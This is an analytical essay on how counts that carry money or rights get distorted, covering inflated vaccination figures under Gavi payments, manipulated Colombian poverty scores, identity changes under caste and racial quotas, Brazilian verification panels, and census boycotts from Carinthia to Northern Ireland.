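In *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (The Lancet, 2008), Lim, Stein and colleagues checked official vaccination figures against household surveys. They covered 193 countries between 1986 and 2006 and, according to University of Washington Magazine's *Too many children are missing shots, IHME finds*, looked more closely at 51 that received Gavi funding. The Kenyan newspaper Nation reports that vaccination coverage had risen by 9% since 1999 in the official figures but by only 4.9% in the surveys. Two thirds of the countries in the payment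 scheme over-reported. Governments in those countries counted nearly 14 million children, while the surveys pointed to 7.4 million, according to HealthDay's *Independent audit of global child immunizations urged*. At 20 dollars per child, the difference would be worth about 130 million dollars.

Part of this gap could be innocent. A ministry that used to leave many vaccinations unrecorded and then improves its records will report a rise even if clinics vaccinate no more children than before. If the ministry is paid for additional vaccinated children, it will be paid for this rise too, because the increase is measured from an old figure that was too low.

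Surveys can also be wrong, because parents forget doses, and this makes an accurate official figure look inflated. A United Nations University article on COVID-19 vaccination, where survey and official figures also disagreed, examines survey errors as a possible cause. But if parents forget doses at about the same rate in every survey, the error affects the measured level of coverage much more than its growth. Lim and colleagues' comparison of growth is therefore more convincing than a comparison of levels in a single year would be.

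Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, looked more directly at the effect of the payments. According to the Center for Global Development's summary, they estimate that the policy led to a 5% overestimate of coverage across 41 African countries. This figure isn't directly comparable to the near doubling that Lim and colleagues found, because it refers to total coverage and theirs refers to the increase. If coverage rises from 60% to 64% of children and a government reports 67%, the reported level is about 5% too high, but the reported increase is seven points instead of four. Because Gavi paid for the increase, a small exaggeration of the total could lead to a large overpayment.

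A government may also pass on a false number in good faith. Sandefur and Glassman found that when African governments replaced school fees with grants per pupil, official enrolment began to diverge from household surveys. Schools now received money for each extra pupil they reported, and the ministry that paid them was misled. Quartz's *The infrastructure Africa really needs is better data reporting* reports that official figures overstated enrolment in 15 of the 21 countries the two economists examined. A health ministry that relies on its clinics' reports can be misled in the same way, so the gap between official figures and surveys does not show at which level someone inflated the count.

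Lim and colleagues called for independent monitoring wherever donors pay for results. Gavi replied that a 2007 evaluation had found that the payments helped to raise vaccination rates, although some countries might under-report or over-report. It commissioned a further study of data quality and set up a team of experts. But it defended the use of government figures because it needed timely data and its board wanted to strengthen national record-keeping rather than build a parallel system.

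### After officials learned the formula

In Colombia, local officials inflated the number of people eligible for benefits by lowering their poverty scores. From 1994, municipalities interviewed families about their housing, education, income and household members, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns and cities, families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the program, while municipalities carried out the interviews and processed the data.

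Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people. At first, many Colombians thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities held far more interviews around the elections of the mid-1990s. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the scoring formula to local officials. From 1998, far fewer people scored just above the eligibility cutoff of 47 than at or just below it, and this gap grew in the following years.

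The recorded scores mostly matched the answers on file, so whoever lowered the scores had usually changed the answers too. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these people, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same supervisor. Some families also lied about their circumstances, but lies by individual families cannot explain so many identical scores on one day.

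Politicians stood to gain votes for themselves or their parties. In municipalities where the previous mayoral election had been close, the drop at 47 was larger during the six months before the next election. Camacho and Conover found no such link in the six months before that, or in the same months a year earlier. The drop tended to be smaller in places with more community organisations and newspaper readers, though this evidence is weaker because those places may differ in other ways.

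To find out what the scores should have looked like, the economists applied the same formula to answers from the national household surveys of 1993, 1997 and 2003, which did not affect anyone's benefits. These scores show no drop at 47. The recession of 1999 is therefore an unlikely cause, since it should have affected the 2003 survey too. The formula itself does not produce unusually many scores below 47 either. The balance between poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly stable, which makes it unlikely that interviewers moving on to poorer areas caused the drop. Greater poverty would in any case have lowered scores in general, without creating a sharp drop at the exact limit for health insurance.

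Camacho and Conover estimate, very roughly, that three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of all those who should have qualified. They put the cost at about 7% of the health and social security budget. Whether that money was wasted depends on how well the score measured need. The formula was partly at fault if the people with altered scores were as poor as those who truly qualified, but if they were better off, they took resources that could have gone to poorer families.

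In 2003 Colombia introduced a new questionnaire, kept the new scoring formula secret and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Secrecy makes it harder for officials to know which answers would bring a family below the limit, but also for an honest family to tell whether its score is wrong.

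## Changing one's declared identity when it carries rights or burdens

In Colombia, lowering a family's poverty score meant falsifying facts, such as its income or housing, that a visitor could have checked. There is often no such fact to check a declared race or caste against. The Los Angeles Times (2003) described an applicant who had to state his race for the first time when the State University of Rio de Janeiro introduced racial quotas. He chose *pardo*, meaning brown or mixed race, although he considered the term meaningless, and he had given no earlier answer that it could contradict.

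Suppose a woman who has always called herself white begins to call herself brown in the year a quota starts. There are three possible explanations:

- She is lying. She still thinks of herself as white and says otherwise to get a place.
- She has reconsidered. The debate about quotas made her notice how other people treat her, and she now sees herself as brown.
- She had more than one true answer. Her father is white and her mother is brown, and the quota gave her a reason to prefer one box to the other.

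A changed declaration of identity is a misreport only if the person lied, but an official who sees the form cannot tell why the answer changed. People from mixed families often have more than one true answer. Francis and Tannuri-Pianto (2013), in *Endogenous Race in Brazil*, found that students with parents of different races were more likely to identify with their mother's race than with their father's.

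Whether an answer is true also depends on what the counting rule measures. *Brazil's New Problem With Blackness* describes a man who applied for a quota place in medicine at the Federal University of Pelotas because of his family history. His grandfather had lost an inheritance after being accused of "soiling the family blood". That history would give the grandson a good claim under a rule based on descent, but it would be irrelevant under a rule based on appearance.

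### Castes in colonial Punjab

In the late nineteenth century, farmers in Punjab, a province of British India, were losing land to moneylenders. The British, who recruited many soldiers from the province's landowning castes, feared a revolt. Under the Punjab Alienation of Land Act, which took effect in June 1901, members of castes listed as "agricultural" could sell or mortgage land only to members of listed castes. These castes owned most of the land, so almost none remained for anyone else to buy. From 1902 the government also used the list to decide who could receive land in the canal colonies, a former desert that it had irrigated.

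Officials soon reported several ways around the law. Some castes lobbied to join the list, and some moneylenders had a member of a listed caste take a mortgage on their behalf. Other people claimed to belong to a listed caste, and sometimes a whole group applied to change its caste's name in the records.

Cassan (2013), in *Identity Based Policies and Identity Manipulation*, estimated how many people changed their declared caste. The censuses from 1881 to 1921 do not track individuals, so he looked for castes whose numbers changed more than births, deaths and migration could explain. The listed castes grew slightly more slowly than the others before 1901 and faster afterwards, a swing of about eight percentage points per decade.

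An eight-point change in the gap between the two groups' growth rates means that about 4% of the unlisted castes switched in each decade, not 8%, because everyone who switches makes one group smaller and the other larger. The two groups were about the same size, so if 4% of the unlisted castes switch, their group shrinks by 4% and the listed castes grow by about 4%. Over two decades, this adds up to roughly 8% of the unlisted castes. Cassan's more exact calculation gives about 656,000 people by 1921, or 7.5%.

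The swing probably did not come from plague, malaria and influenza, which killed millions of people in these decades and could have hit some castes harder than others. The same castes also lived in neighbouring princely states, where the epidemics were probably similar but the law did not apply, and there the listed castes did not grow faster than the others after 1901. Migration cannot explain the swing either, because it remains even if every immigrant after 1901 belonged to a listed caste and every emigrant to an unlisted one. If the law had made the listed castes prosperous enough to raise more children, they should have had a larger share of young children in 1911, but their share was slightly smaller. The swing was also up to three times as large in districts with access to canal land, where belonging to a listed caste was worth more.

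Cassan estimates that people who had switched caste received between 3.9% and 8.2% of the land the government distributed. This figure is much rougher, because the land records give only district totals and do not show which owners had switched.

The census had no link to the office that administered the land law, so nobody could gain land by misleading a census-taker. Cassan therefore thinks the census probably understates how many people claimed a new caste before land officials. The lack of a link also makes it less certain that everyone who switched caste in the census was lying, although some may have lied to keep their story consistent or because they didn't know the two offices were separate. The report on the 1911 census blamed the Act for a tendency to claim kinship with listed castes. But associations all over India were also seeking new names and a higher standing for their castes,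 and some of their members may have believed the claims. Cassan writes of "manipulation" because he cannot tell from his data whether anyone's sense of identity had changed.

### American states that banned affirmative action

Several American states have banned racial preferences in public hiring, contracting and college admissions. In *Incentives to Identify*, Antman and Duncan (2015) used census surveys to study how people's racial identity changed after such bans. The surveys ask about ancestry and race separately, so someone who reports Chinese and Irish ancestry may or may not identify as Asian.

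At first the results seemed to follow the incentives closely. After a ban on affirmative action, people with both black and other ancestry were about 30% less likely to identify as black, which no longer gave them an advantage. People with both Asian and other ancestry were about 20% more likely to identify as Asian, which would make sense if being Asian had been a disadvantage before the ban.

Antman and Duncan (2019) corrected half of this finding in a comment also titled *Incentives to Identify*. Their computer code had failed to recognise answers such as "African American" when people gave them as their second ancestry. The error affected only 0.55% of the sample, but the group with mixed black ancestry was small, and about half of the people in it did not belong there. After the correction, the share of that group identifying as black rose from 49% to 91%, and the effect of a ban changed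 from a large fall to a small rise.

The error did not affect the Asian results. With data up to 2017, Antman and Duncan found that after a ban, people who named an Asian ancestry first and another second were about 12% more likely to identify as Asian. For those who named the Asian ancestry second, and so probably had more distant Asian relatives, the increase was 21%, or 13 percentage points from a base of 62%. Among children with mixed African ancestry, black identification rose by 2% to 4%. The increase among adults was smaller and often not statistically distinguishable from zero.

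The Asian figures are consistent with people playing down an identity while it puts them at a disadvantage, as some Americans with African ancestry once did when they passed as white. But the people in the surveys reported their Asian ancestry on the same form, and the change was only in whether they also called themselves Asian. Their answers to a census survey also could not harm anyone's college application. This looks more like choosing between true answers, or following a habit formed elsewhere, than like lying.

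The small rise in black identification is harder to explain by incentives, because these people had lost a benefit. Antman and Duncan suggest that the bans may have prompted more discussion of race, or that affirmative action had made some people with distant minority relatives reluctant to claim the identity. Either could also have raised Asian identification, so the end of a disadvantage may not explain all of the Asian increase. The difference in size between the two increases does not rule this out, because over 90% of people with mixed black ancestry already identified as black, which left little room for a rise.

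### Students at the University of Brasília

For much of the twentieth century, Brazilians who rose in society tended to describe themselves as lighter. Quotas created an incentive for people to describe themselves as darker. In 2004 the University of Brasília reserved 20% of the places in each department for applicants who identified as black.

Francis and Tannuri-Pianto (2012), in *Using Brazil's Racial Continuum to Examine the Short-Term Effects of Affirmative Action*, compared students admitted before and after the change. According to *Analysis finds benefits to racial quotas in Brazilian higher education* (2012), they interviewed more than 2,000 students and asked them to choose one of five racial groups. They also photographed more than 700 students and had a panel of Brazilians rate their skin tone from one to seven. They could then compare the race a student declared on the application,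 when a place might depend on it, with the student's answer in the interview, when nothing depended on it, and with the panel's rating.

Once the quota existed, some students who had told the university they were black told the interviewers they were not. Francis explained to The Emory Wheel that this pattern appeared among the second-darkest fifth of students. The darkest fifth also became more likely to call themselves black, but they did so to both the university and the interviewers. The quota thus seems to have led the second-darkest fifth to misrepresent themselves and the darkest fifth to see themselves differently.

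Some of the apparent misrepresentation may come from differences between the questions on the form and in the interview. Times Higher Education reported that the quota was for students who were *negro*, which it explained as black or mixed race. A mixed-race student could therefore claim a quota place on the form and choose an intermediate group in the interview without contradicting herself.

The available answers affect how people identify themselves even when they have nothing to gain. In a survey described in *Unmixing for Race Making in Brazil*, almost half of the mixed-race respondents chose white when they had to choose between white and black. Mentioning quotas for black people nearly doubled the share who chose black. The respondents were not applying for anything, so the mention must have changed their answers for some reason other than personal benefit, perhaps by changing what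 they took "black" to mean.

Francis-Tan and Tannuri-Pianto later surveyed people from the Brasília study who had finished college, and found that the shift towards black and darker categories had lasted. (Francis had changed his surname.)

Brazilians as a whole have moved the same way. Freeman, Telles and Goldberg (2024), in *The changing relationship between racial identity and skin color in Brazil*, analysed six surveys from 2010 to 2023 in which interviewers also rated each person's skin colour. Among people with medium skin, the estimated share who called themselves black rose from 8% to 31%. The share of light-skinned people who called themselves brown rose from 22% to 38%, though partly because interviewers had begun to rate more people as light. Quotas and pride in black identity both grew in these years, and the surveys cannot separate their effects. But the trend was much the same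 at every level of education, which suggests that the hope of a quota place was not the main cause, since quotas for universities and government jobs mainly benefit people with more education.

### Letting a panel decide

Until 2016, Brazilian quotas relied mostly on the applicant's word. Black student groups complained that people everyone treated as white were taking the places. Moraes Silva, Toste Daflon and Giraut (2023), in *Seeing Race Like a State*, found that 35 federal universities and institutes, a third of the total, had set up permanent panels to check undergraduate applicants, up from three in 2016. Also in 2016, the government made panels compulsory for federal civil-service jobs, and in 2018 it told those panels to judge only a candidate's *phenotype*, meaning visible features such as skin colour and hair.

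Applicants are judged on appearance because discrimination depends on it. The sociologist Luiz Augusto Campos told The Brazilian Report that the outside check is meant to "simulate the eyes of society". Black student groups made the same point against applicants who cited a black grandparent. In one campaign, dark-skinned students used signs to ask whether having a white grandmother made them white.

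Of the 30 institutions that disclosed who sat on their panels, 28 used their own professors and staff. Nineteen included members of centres for Afro-Brazilian studies, and 15 included people from civil society or social movements. Most also wanted a mix of members, for example by gender and colour. One administrator told Moraes Silva and colleagues that the panels should instead resemble a jury of ordinary people, perhaps including some who discriminate, if the aim was to capture how society sees a candidate.

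At UFRRJ, a federal university in Rio de Janeiro state, for example, the panel has five members and decides by majority, according to the recruitment rules in *Das vagas reservadas às pessoas pretas e pardas, indígenas e quilombolas*. It must ignore evidence of ancestry as well as medical, genetic and anthropological reports. The university films the session, and the recording serves as evidence if the candidate appeals.

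Under the Brazilian government's *Decreto nº 12.536, de 27 de junho de 2025* (2025), a panel for federal jobs must accept a candidate's declaration if it has reasonable doubt about their phenotype. This makes false claims more likely to succeed but honest candidates less likely to lose a place. Since 2025, the authorities can eliminate a candidate from the whole competition only if an inquiry confirms fraud or bad faith, so a panel can disagree with a candidate's declaration without accusing them of lying.

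Panels' error rates are hard to estimate because there is no independent true answer to compare their decisions with. Brazilians tend to agree about who is white but agree less about who is brown and who is black. According to Moraes Silva and colleagues, light-skinned people who call themselves pardo are more likely to be refused, and often feel unfairly treated. The number of people whose claims could be disputed may be large, since 47% of Brazilians called themselves pardo in 2019.

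An interview can also favor candidates who know how to talk about racism. One early panel accepted a light-skinned blonde woman after she said she had to straighten her hair to get a sales job. Candidates who look the same but never learned to describe such experiences may do worse, and poorer candidates are probably less likely to have learned. The prospect of an interview may also keep some candidates from applying. At one university in the south, fewer applicants declared themselves black or brown after panels began, though this may be because the panels deterred false claims.

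Some people object to the inspection itself. In 2016 an institute in the state of Pará gave its panel a form for doubtful cases that listed the shape of the nose, lips, jaw and skull and the colour of the gums. Critics compared it to nineteenth-century eugenics. The government issued its 2018 rules partly in response, but panels that judge phenotype still have to examine people's bodies to decide whether they count as black.

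### Documents and community recognition

An old document can show how someone was classified before a benefit existed. The Federal Fluminense University accepted birth certificates and military papers that stated a person's colour. One panel member told Moraes Silva and colleagues that a federal university could not contradict such a certificate, because the university was part of the state. But many Brazilians have no such document, and an old entry may record only a clerk's opinion. Relying on old documents also prevents people from benefiting from a sincere change of mind. The Federal University of Espírito Santo refused to consider earlier records.

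Appearance is an even poorer guide to whether someone is Indigenous. When recruiting professors, the Federal University of Paraná uses a panel for black candidates but checks documents for Indigenous candidates and *quilombolas* (*Resolução nº 19/25-CEPE*, 2025). *Quilombolas* are members of communities with their own history and a presumed black ancestry. Brazil's *Lei nº 15.142, de 3 de junho de 2025* (2025) defines an Indigenous person as someone who identifies with an Indigenous community and whom its members recognise as one of them, whether or not that person lives in Indigenous territory.

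Community recognition leaves the decision with people who know the applicant and have a reason to care about false claims. It also gives them power over the applicant. Someone who has quarrelled with community leaders, or whose family left long ago, may struggle to get recognition, while a leader could grant it as a favour. The method is of little use for a category such as pardo, which covers nearly half of a country's population and has no single community to recognise applicants.

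### When to accept the declaration

The strongest reason to accept every declaration is that any check can reject honest people. The Brazilian black movement spent decades urging people not to pass as white, and panels now tell some of those who followed its advice that they are not black. Accepting declarations also costs little to administer and spares applicants an inspection. Brazilian supporters of quotas originally preferred self-declaration partly to avoid inspections, because opponents had presented the quotas as a threat to privacy and to people's own identities.

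A policy can still serve its purpose when some people make false claims. In Brasília, the share of students with the darkest skin rose from 5.6% to 9%, and those who gained places came from poorer families than those who lost them. However, a university committee examined applicants' photographs, and very light-skinned applicants could expect to fail this check, which may have limited false claims. The results therefore may not hold where declarations go unchecked.

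Checking is most justified when places are scarce, because each false claim can take a place from someone else. A university place is also worth a great deal to an applicant, who has much more to gain from lying than someone filling in a census. If people come to believe that false claims are common, they may stop supporting the quota.

Employers can also benefit from a doubtful declaration, and those that do have little reason to question it. Rich (2013), in *Affirmative Action in the Era of Elective Race*, describes how Harvard Law School, which reportedly struggled to recruit minority professors, improved its diversity record by listing Elizabeth Warren as Native American. Warren, who later ran for the Senate, said she had neither sought nor received any advantage from the identity.

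In Brazil, declarations also affect the size of the quota, because the share of places that federal universities reserve depends on the share of people in each state who call themselves black or brown. If more people do so, the quota grows, even if they never apply for a place. Checking applicants doesn't prevent this, because nobody checks the declarations that determine the quota's size.

### Telling a lie from a change of mind

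A change of identity just after a new benefit begins does not prove that anyone lied. It helps to see what people say where nothing depends on their answer, and what they say once the benefit has ended. The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Answer where it brings a benefit | Answer where it brings nothing | Answer after the benefit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Changes | Usually stays the same | Usually changes back |
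| Sincere reconsideration | Changes | Changes too | Mostly persists |
| Choice among true answers | Changes | Depends on the question | May change back, without any lie |

The Brasília study comes closest to a full test. The darkest students called themselves black in the interview as well as on the application, and the general shift lasted beyond college, when admission no longer depended on it. This suggests that many of them sincerely reconsidered their identity, but it is not conclusive, because graduates could still hope to benefit from other quotas, which have included federal jobs since 2014.

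In the United States, people with mixed black ancestry did not stop identifying as black after a ban ended the benefit, as one would expect if few of them had adopted the identity to get it. In Punjab, people changed their declared castes as soon as the benefit appeared, and the change was greatest where the benefit was largest. But Cassan's data end in 1921, while the law was still in force, so they cannot show whether people would have returned to their old castes without the law.

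Comparing people's answers can help a government estimate how much a rule distorts what people declare, but it would be poor grounds for taking away an individual student's place. A careful liar repeats the lie to every interviewer, and an honest person of mixed descent may give different answers to different questions.

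## Census boycotts and counts that fail

People who distrust a question about their identity can refuse to answer it instead of changing their answer. If enough of them refuse, the authorities may get an unusable count or no count at all.

### Who gains by refusing

Suppose a minority gains language rights at 20% of the population and actually makes up 22%. If a quarter of its members boycott the census, the members who respond make up 16.5% of the population. That is the measured share if the statistical office keeps the boycotters in the total. If it drops them, the share is 17.5% (16.5 out of 94.5). The minority loses the right in both cases. A boycott by about 9% of its members would be enough to lose it if boycotters stay in the total, or about 11% if they are dropped.

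Now suppose the minority makes up 18% of the population and 15% of the majority refuse to be counted. The census misses 12.3% of the population, so the minority's share rises to 18 out of 87.7, or 20.5%, and it gains a right it would not have had under a full count.

| Who refuses | True minority share | Share if refusers leave the total | Share if refusers stay in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the minority | 22% | 17.5% | 16.5% |
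| 15% of the majority | 18% | 20.5% | 18% |

Refusing therefore never raises the share of the refuser's own group. A minority that wants the right should take part, and so should a majority that wants to prevent it. Refusing changes the number in a person's favour only if they want the other group to prevail. A minority member who doesn't want bilingual street signs can help to prevent them by refusing, whether or not refusers are counted in the total. A majority member who supports the signs can help the minority by refusing, but only if refusers are left out of the total.

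The organisers of most boycotts hope to force the authorities to abandon the count. Whether this helps the organisers depends on what the authorities use instead.

### Carinthia, 1976

Carinthia is a province in southern Austria with a Slovene-speaking minority. Article 7 of the 1955 State Treaty, which restored Austria's independence, requires place-name signs in both German and the minority language in districts with a Slovene, Croat or mixed population. The treaty sets no minimum size for the minority.

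In 1972 the government set the threshold at 20% and applied it using the 1961 census. According to the House of Austrian History's *Road Sign Conflict*, this gave bilingual signs to 205 localities in 36 municipalities. German-speaking opponents tore the signs down within weeks, while the police mostly looked on. Many opponents feared that Slovene signs would support a later Yugoslav claim to the area. They demanded a special count of the minority before any new signs went up.

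The Slovene organisations opposed such a count. They argued that the treaty did not make their rights depend on a percentage, and that Austrian censuses since 1920 had aimed to make the minority look small. There were also older reasons for distrust. Prochazka (2018) recalls in *Minderheitensprachen zählen!* that in the Austrian census of 1910 some officials in Bohemia abbreviated Czech (*tschechisch*) to "tsch" on the forms, and that someone later added "deu" to make it "deutsch" (German). In 1939, under Nazi rule, about 43,000 people in Austria declared that they spoke Slovene, but fewer than 7,700 declared themselves Slovenes.

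In July 1976 parliament unanimously passed a law that set the threshold for signs at 25% and ordered a secret count of mother tongues for 14 November. According to a press report from that year, *Austria's language strife*, the count would cover the whole country to spare Slovene feelings, nobody had to take part and the results would serve only as guidance. The law, Austria's *Ethnic Groups Act* (1976), also provides that nobody has to prove they belong to an ethnic group. The state therefore needed to know how many Slovenes lived in each village to apply the threshold, but could not require anyone to say they were Slovene.

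The Slovene organisations called on their members in Carinthia to stay away or hand in a blank form. In the rest of Austria, they asked sympathisers to declare Slovene as their mother tongue. Mayors of Croat and mixed municipalities in Burgenland, in eastern Austria, protested differently, by urging people to answer "German". They said in a leaflet, which Prochazka quotes, that signs and other "rights" would only isolate them.

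Ermacora (1977), in *Volksgruppenausgleich in Österreich?*, reported that turnout was below 50% in Austria as a whole but above 85% in Carinthia, although Slovenes there had largely followed the boycott. Slovene speakers made up only about 3% of Carinthia's population in ordinary censuses, so all of them could have stayed at home with little effect on turnout.

The 1976 count recorded 2,535 Slovenes in southern Carinthia. The 1981 census recorded about 15,200 Slovene speakers in the province's mixed-language area, six times as many. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the 1976 count asked about mother tongue and the 1981 census about everyday language, but the boycott is the obvious reason for most of the gap. If five sixths of the Slovenes in a village stayed away and everyone else took part, the village would have had to be two-thirds Slovene for Slovenes to reach 25% of those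 counted. In Vienna, 4,747 people declared Slovene as their mother tongue, more than in all of Carinthia. Many of them misreported their mother tongue out of solidarity.

Because the boycott had made the results useless, the government had to choose the places for signs in some other way. Country Studies, a series of handbooks from the US Library of Congress, describes the chosen places as ones where the minority "was believed to be over 25 percent". A 1977 regulation provided for 91 signs in eight municipalities, fewer than half as many signs as in 1972. This list was close to what a German-nationalist association had demanded five years earlier. The authorities did not put up all of these signs, according to the Austrian Constitutional Court's *Place Name Signs in Carinthia*.

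The boycott stopped the count but did not prevent the reduction in signs. It is uncertain whether Slovenes would have done better by taking part. They might have reached 25% in more than eight municipalities, or they might have produced a low official figure that would have been harder to challenge later.

The Austrian Constitutional Court struck down the 25% threshold in 2001. It reviewed the law in the case of a lawyer who had challenged a speeding ticket from St. Kanzian, arguing that the boundary sign there was invalid because it was only in German. Ermacora had already noted in 1977 that there were more arguments against the threshold's compatibility with the treaty than for it. The court considered a minority of more than 10%, measured by censuses over a longer period, sufficient in St. Kanzian. In a later decision, summarised on the legal database Jusline, it relied on ordinary census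 data from 1971 to 2001 and saw no reason to doubt them. Slovenes had boycotted the count designed to decide their rights, but the ordinary censuses in which they had taken part later helped them win some of those rights back.

### Officials who stop the count

In Belgium, the officials who were supposed to carry out the census refused to do so. Under a 1932 law, a municipality had to offer services in a second language once the census showed that 30% of its residents spoke it, and a change in the majority language could change its official language. The 1947 census recorded large gains for French around Brussels. The government held back the language results until 1954, when three more municipalities joined the bilingual capital and four others had to start offering services in French.

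Flemish politicians objected that the census had turned into a referendum. Many residents spoke both languages, and French had more prestige, so a Dutch speaker might name French because he wished to be associated with it. Before the next census, many Flemish mayors announced that they would not distribute forms with language questions. The state depended on mayors to run the census, so they could stop it whatever the residents thought. In 1961 parliament removed the language questions from the census, so the language count never took place and no participation figure exists. Over the next two years, parliament fixed the border between the languages by law.

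This refusal worked because the alternative, a fixed border, suited the people who refused. The Dutch-speaking share around Brussels had been falling, and the border prevented further losses however many French speakers moved in. But it also created new disputes. The law moved Voeren, a group of villages with many French speakers, to a Flemish province, and a fight over its mayor brought down the national government in 1987.

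North Macedonia's 2011 census collapsed over the question of who was a resident. Minority language rights there begin at 20% of the population, and many Albanians had moved abroad for work. Under the counting rule, people absent for more than a year did not count as residents. Officials disagreed about whether census-takers were applying this rule or recording absent people from documents that relatives showed them. The census commission resigned with a few days of counting left, and the government abandoned the census. It published no results, so the 2002 census, in which Albanians made up about 25%, remained in use for another decade.

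When the country tried again in 2021, some residents boycotted the census. The statistical office took basic data from registers for about 132,000 people who had not taken part, 7.2% of residents, but the registers did not show their ethnicity. The office included these people in the total, which put the Albanian share at 24.3%. Leaving them out would have made the share 26.2%, and also adding the citizens abroad who registered for the census would have made it 29.5%.

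All three figures are above 20%, so the boycott could not affect the national status of Albanian. But local language rights depend on the same percentage, and in a municipality near 20%, how the census treats 7% of the residents could decide whether those rights apply. Cooley (2022), in *It Will Do No More than Annoy the Protestants*, notes that the local threshold has led ethnic groups to campaign for participation in the census.

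### Refusing alone in South Tyrol

In the Italian province of South Tyrol, public jobs and places in government are shared among German, Italian and Ladin speakers in proportion to the size of each group, as Prochazka explains. From 1981 residents had to declare their language group in the census under their own names. The combined declarations determined the size of each group's quota, and each person's declaration determined which quota they could use.

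Some residents refused to declare a language group. Some of them came from mixed families and did not want to choose between their parents' languages, while others thought the quotas kept the groups apart. The best known was Alexander Langer, a teacher and Green politician who had campaigned against the declarations. The refusers were too few to endanger the count. About 65% of residents declared themselves German speakers, 29% Italian and 4% Ladin.

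People who refused to declare a group could not apply for a reserved job or stand in local elections. Langer was still refusing in 1995, so the authorities barred him from running for mayor of Bolzano, the provincial capital. In 1984 Italy's highest administrative court had ruled that people who belonged to none of the three groups needed another option. From 1991 they could declare themselves "other", but they still had to attach themselves to one of the groups to use its quota.

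A Slovene who stayed at home in 1976 faced no such penalty, because the count was voluntary and secret, and any loss of signs affected the whole village. This probably explains much of the difference in participation. A penalty makes a boycott hard to sustain, but it cannot make people regard the question as fair. Someone who picks a group at random to keep a job completes the form but gives no useful information.

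### Protest, tactics and fear

Langer refused in protest against the classification itself, and he accepted a personal loss although he could not change the quotas. The Flemish mayors acted mainly for tactical reasons, since they had good reason to expect a better result without a count. The Carinthian organisations had both motives, because they considered the count a breach of the treaty and also expected the number to be low.

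People who refuse out of fear usually do so privately, not as part of an organised boycott. The Trump administration planned to ask every US household in the 2020 census whether its members were citizens. Opponents argued that immigrants would not return the form for fear that the immigration authorities would see it. Federal law forbids the Census Bureau from sharing individual answers, but a family cannot check whether the government obeys that law.

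An immigrant family that hides from the census gains nothing for itself and can reduce its neighbours' share of political representation and public money, because census counts determine how House seats and federal funds are distributed among the states. The statistician Jean-Michel Durr, in a paper for the 2019 World Statistics Congress, pointed out that an undercount of immigrants could affect a state's or city's representation for a decade. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question, and the 2020 census went ahead without it.

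The number of people a citizenship question would have deterred from responding is uncertain. The Census Bureau had predicted that noticeably fewer households with non-citizens would respond. In 2019 it sent forms with and without the question to about 480,000 randomly selected households and found no significant difference in overall response. With the question, response was somewhat lower in certain areas, including those with many Hispanic residents. The trial lacked the publicity and political conflict of a real census, so it may have understated how much fear would reduce response.

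Each motive calls for a different response. Guarantees of secrecy may persuade frightened people to answer if they trust whoever gives the guarantee, but will not persuade a mayor who expects to do better without a count. He will cooperate only if the likely alternative is worse for him. A protester may take part if the authorities change the question or address the grievance behind the protest. The motives can be hard to tell apart from the outside. *Austria's language strife*, for example, reported that Slovenes also doubted that the results of the 1976 count would stay secret.

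### Deciding whether to ask

In Northern Ireland, the expected political reaction influenced the questions on the census form. Most nationalists, who want a united Ireland, are Catholic, and most unionists, who want to remain in the United Kingdom, are Protestant. In 1971 priests, teachers and politicians refused to complete their forms in protest against the courts' treatment of Catholics. A larger boycott followed in 1981, during a hunger strike by republican prisoners. Some campaigners wanted people to refuse the whole form, while others wanted them to refuse only the question about religion. Leading republicans claimed that the British state might use the answers for intelligence.

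Cooley reports that religion was missing for 9.4% of the population in 1971 and 18.5% in 1981. The 1981 census recorded about 28% as Catholic. If everyone whose religion was missing had been Catholic, the true figure would have been 46.5%. Statisticians could narrow the range between these two figures with other evidence, but the census alone no longer showed how large either community was.

Officials had this experience in mind when they planned the 1991 census. In January 1986 the Irish government, which had recently gained a consultative role in Northern Ireland, proposed a question about knowledge of the Irish language. Northern Ireland's finance department wanted to keep the form short and feared that the question would reduce the response, so it suggested using a household survey instead. The survey included the question in 1987 and found that 11% of people aged 16 to 69, and 26% of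 Catholics, had some knowledge of Irish.

The archives that Cooley studied show how much officials worried about boycotts. Nationalists might boycott the census again if officials refused to include the question on Irish, and unionists might if they included it. Officials reluctantly agreed to include it, largely because the censuses in Wales and Scotland already had questions on Welsh and Gaelic. This precedent made a refusal hard to justify and gave them an answer to unionist objections. The need for data did not decide the matter, since the survey had shown that officials could measure knowledge of Irish without the census. People demanding official recognition of the language have since used the results as evidence.

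In a boycott, the members of a group decide whether they appear in the statistics, but a state can also take that decision from them by refusing to record their answers. Shortly before Myanmar's 2014 census, the government broke a promise and told census-takers not to count people who declared themselves Rohingya, a mostly Muslim group that it does not recognise. According to Durr, more than 1.2 million people, or 2.34% of the population, were left uncounted in parts of three states.

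### What replaces a missing count

When a count fails, an authority that must still apply a threshold or quota needs another basis for it. It usually has four options, and each shifts the decision from the people who would have answered the census to someone else.

The simplest fallback is an older census. Austria used figures from 1961 for its bilingual signs in 1972. Cooley cites the extreme case of Lebanon, which has not held a census since 1932 and still refers to that count when it allocates seats in parliament to religious groups. Lebanese politicians renegotiated the ratio of Christian to Muslim seats in 1989 without a new count. Relying on an old census disadvantages groups that have since grown and gives those that have shrunk a reason to prevent a new count.

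Registers do not depend on people filling in a form, so a boycott cannot affect them directly. Austria replaced its census questionnaires with registers after its 2001 census. But registers seldom include language or ethnicity, and Prochazka points out that Austria has had no census figures on language since the change. A state that added ethnicity to its registers would have to record it alongside each person's name, which many people who refuse the census fear. Registers also let the officials who maintain them decide what to record, and in Spain some of these officials kept thousands of absent residents on their lists to obtain larger grants.

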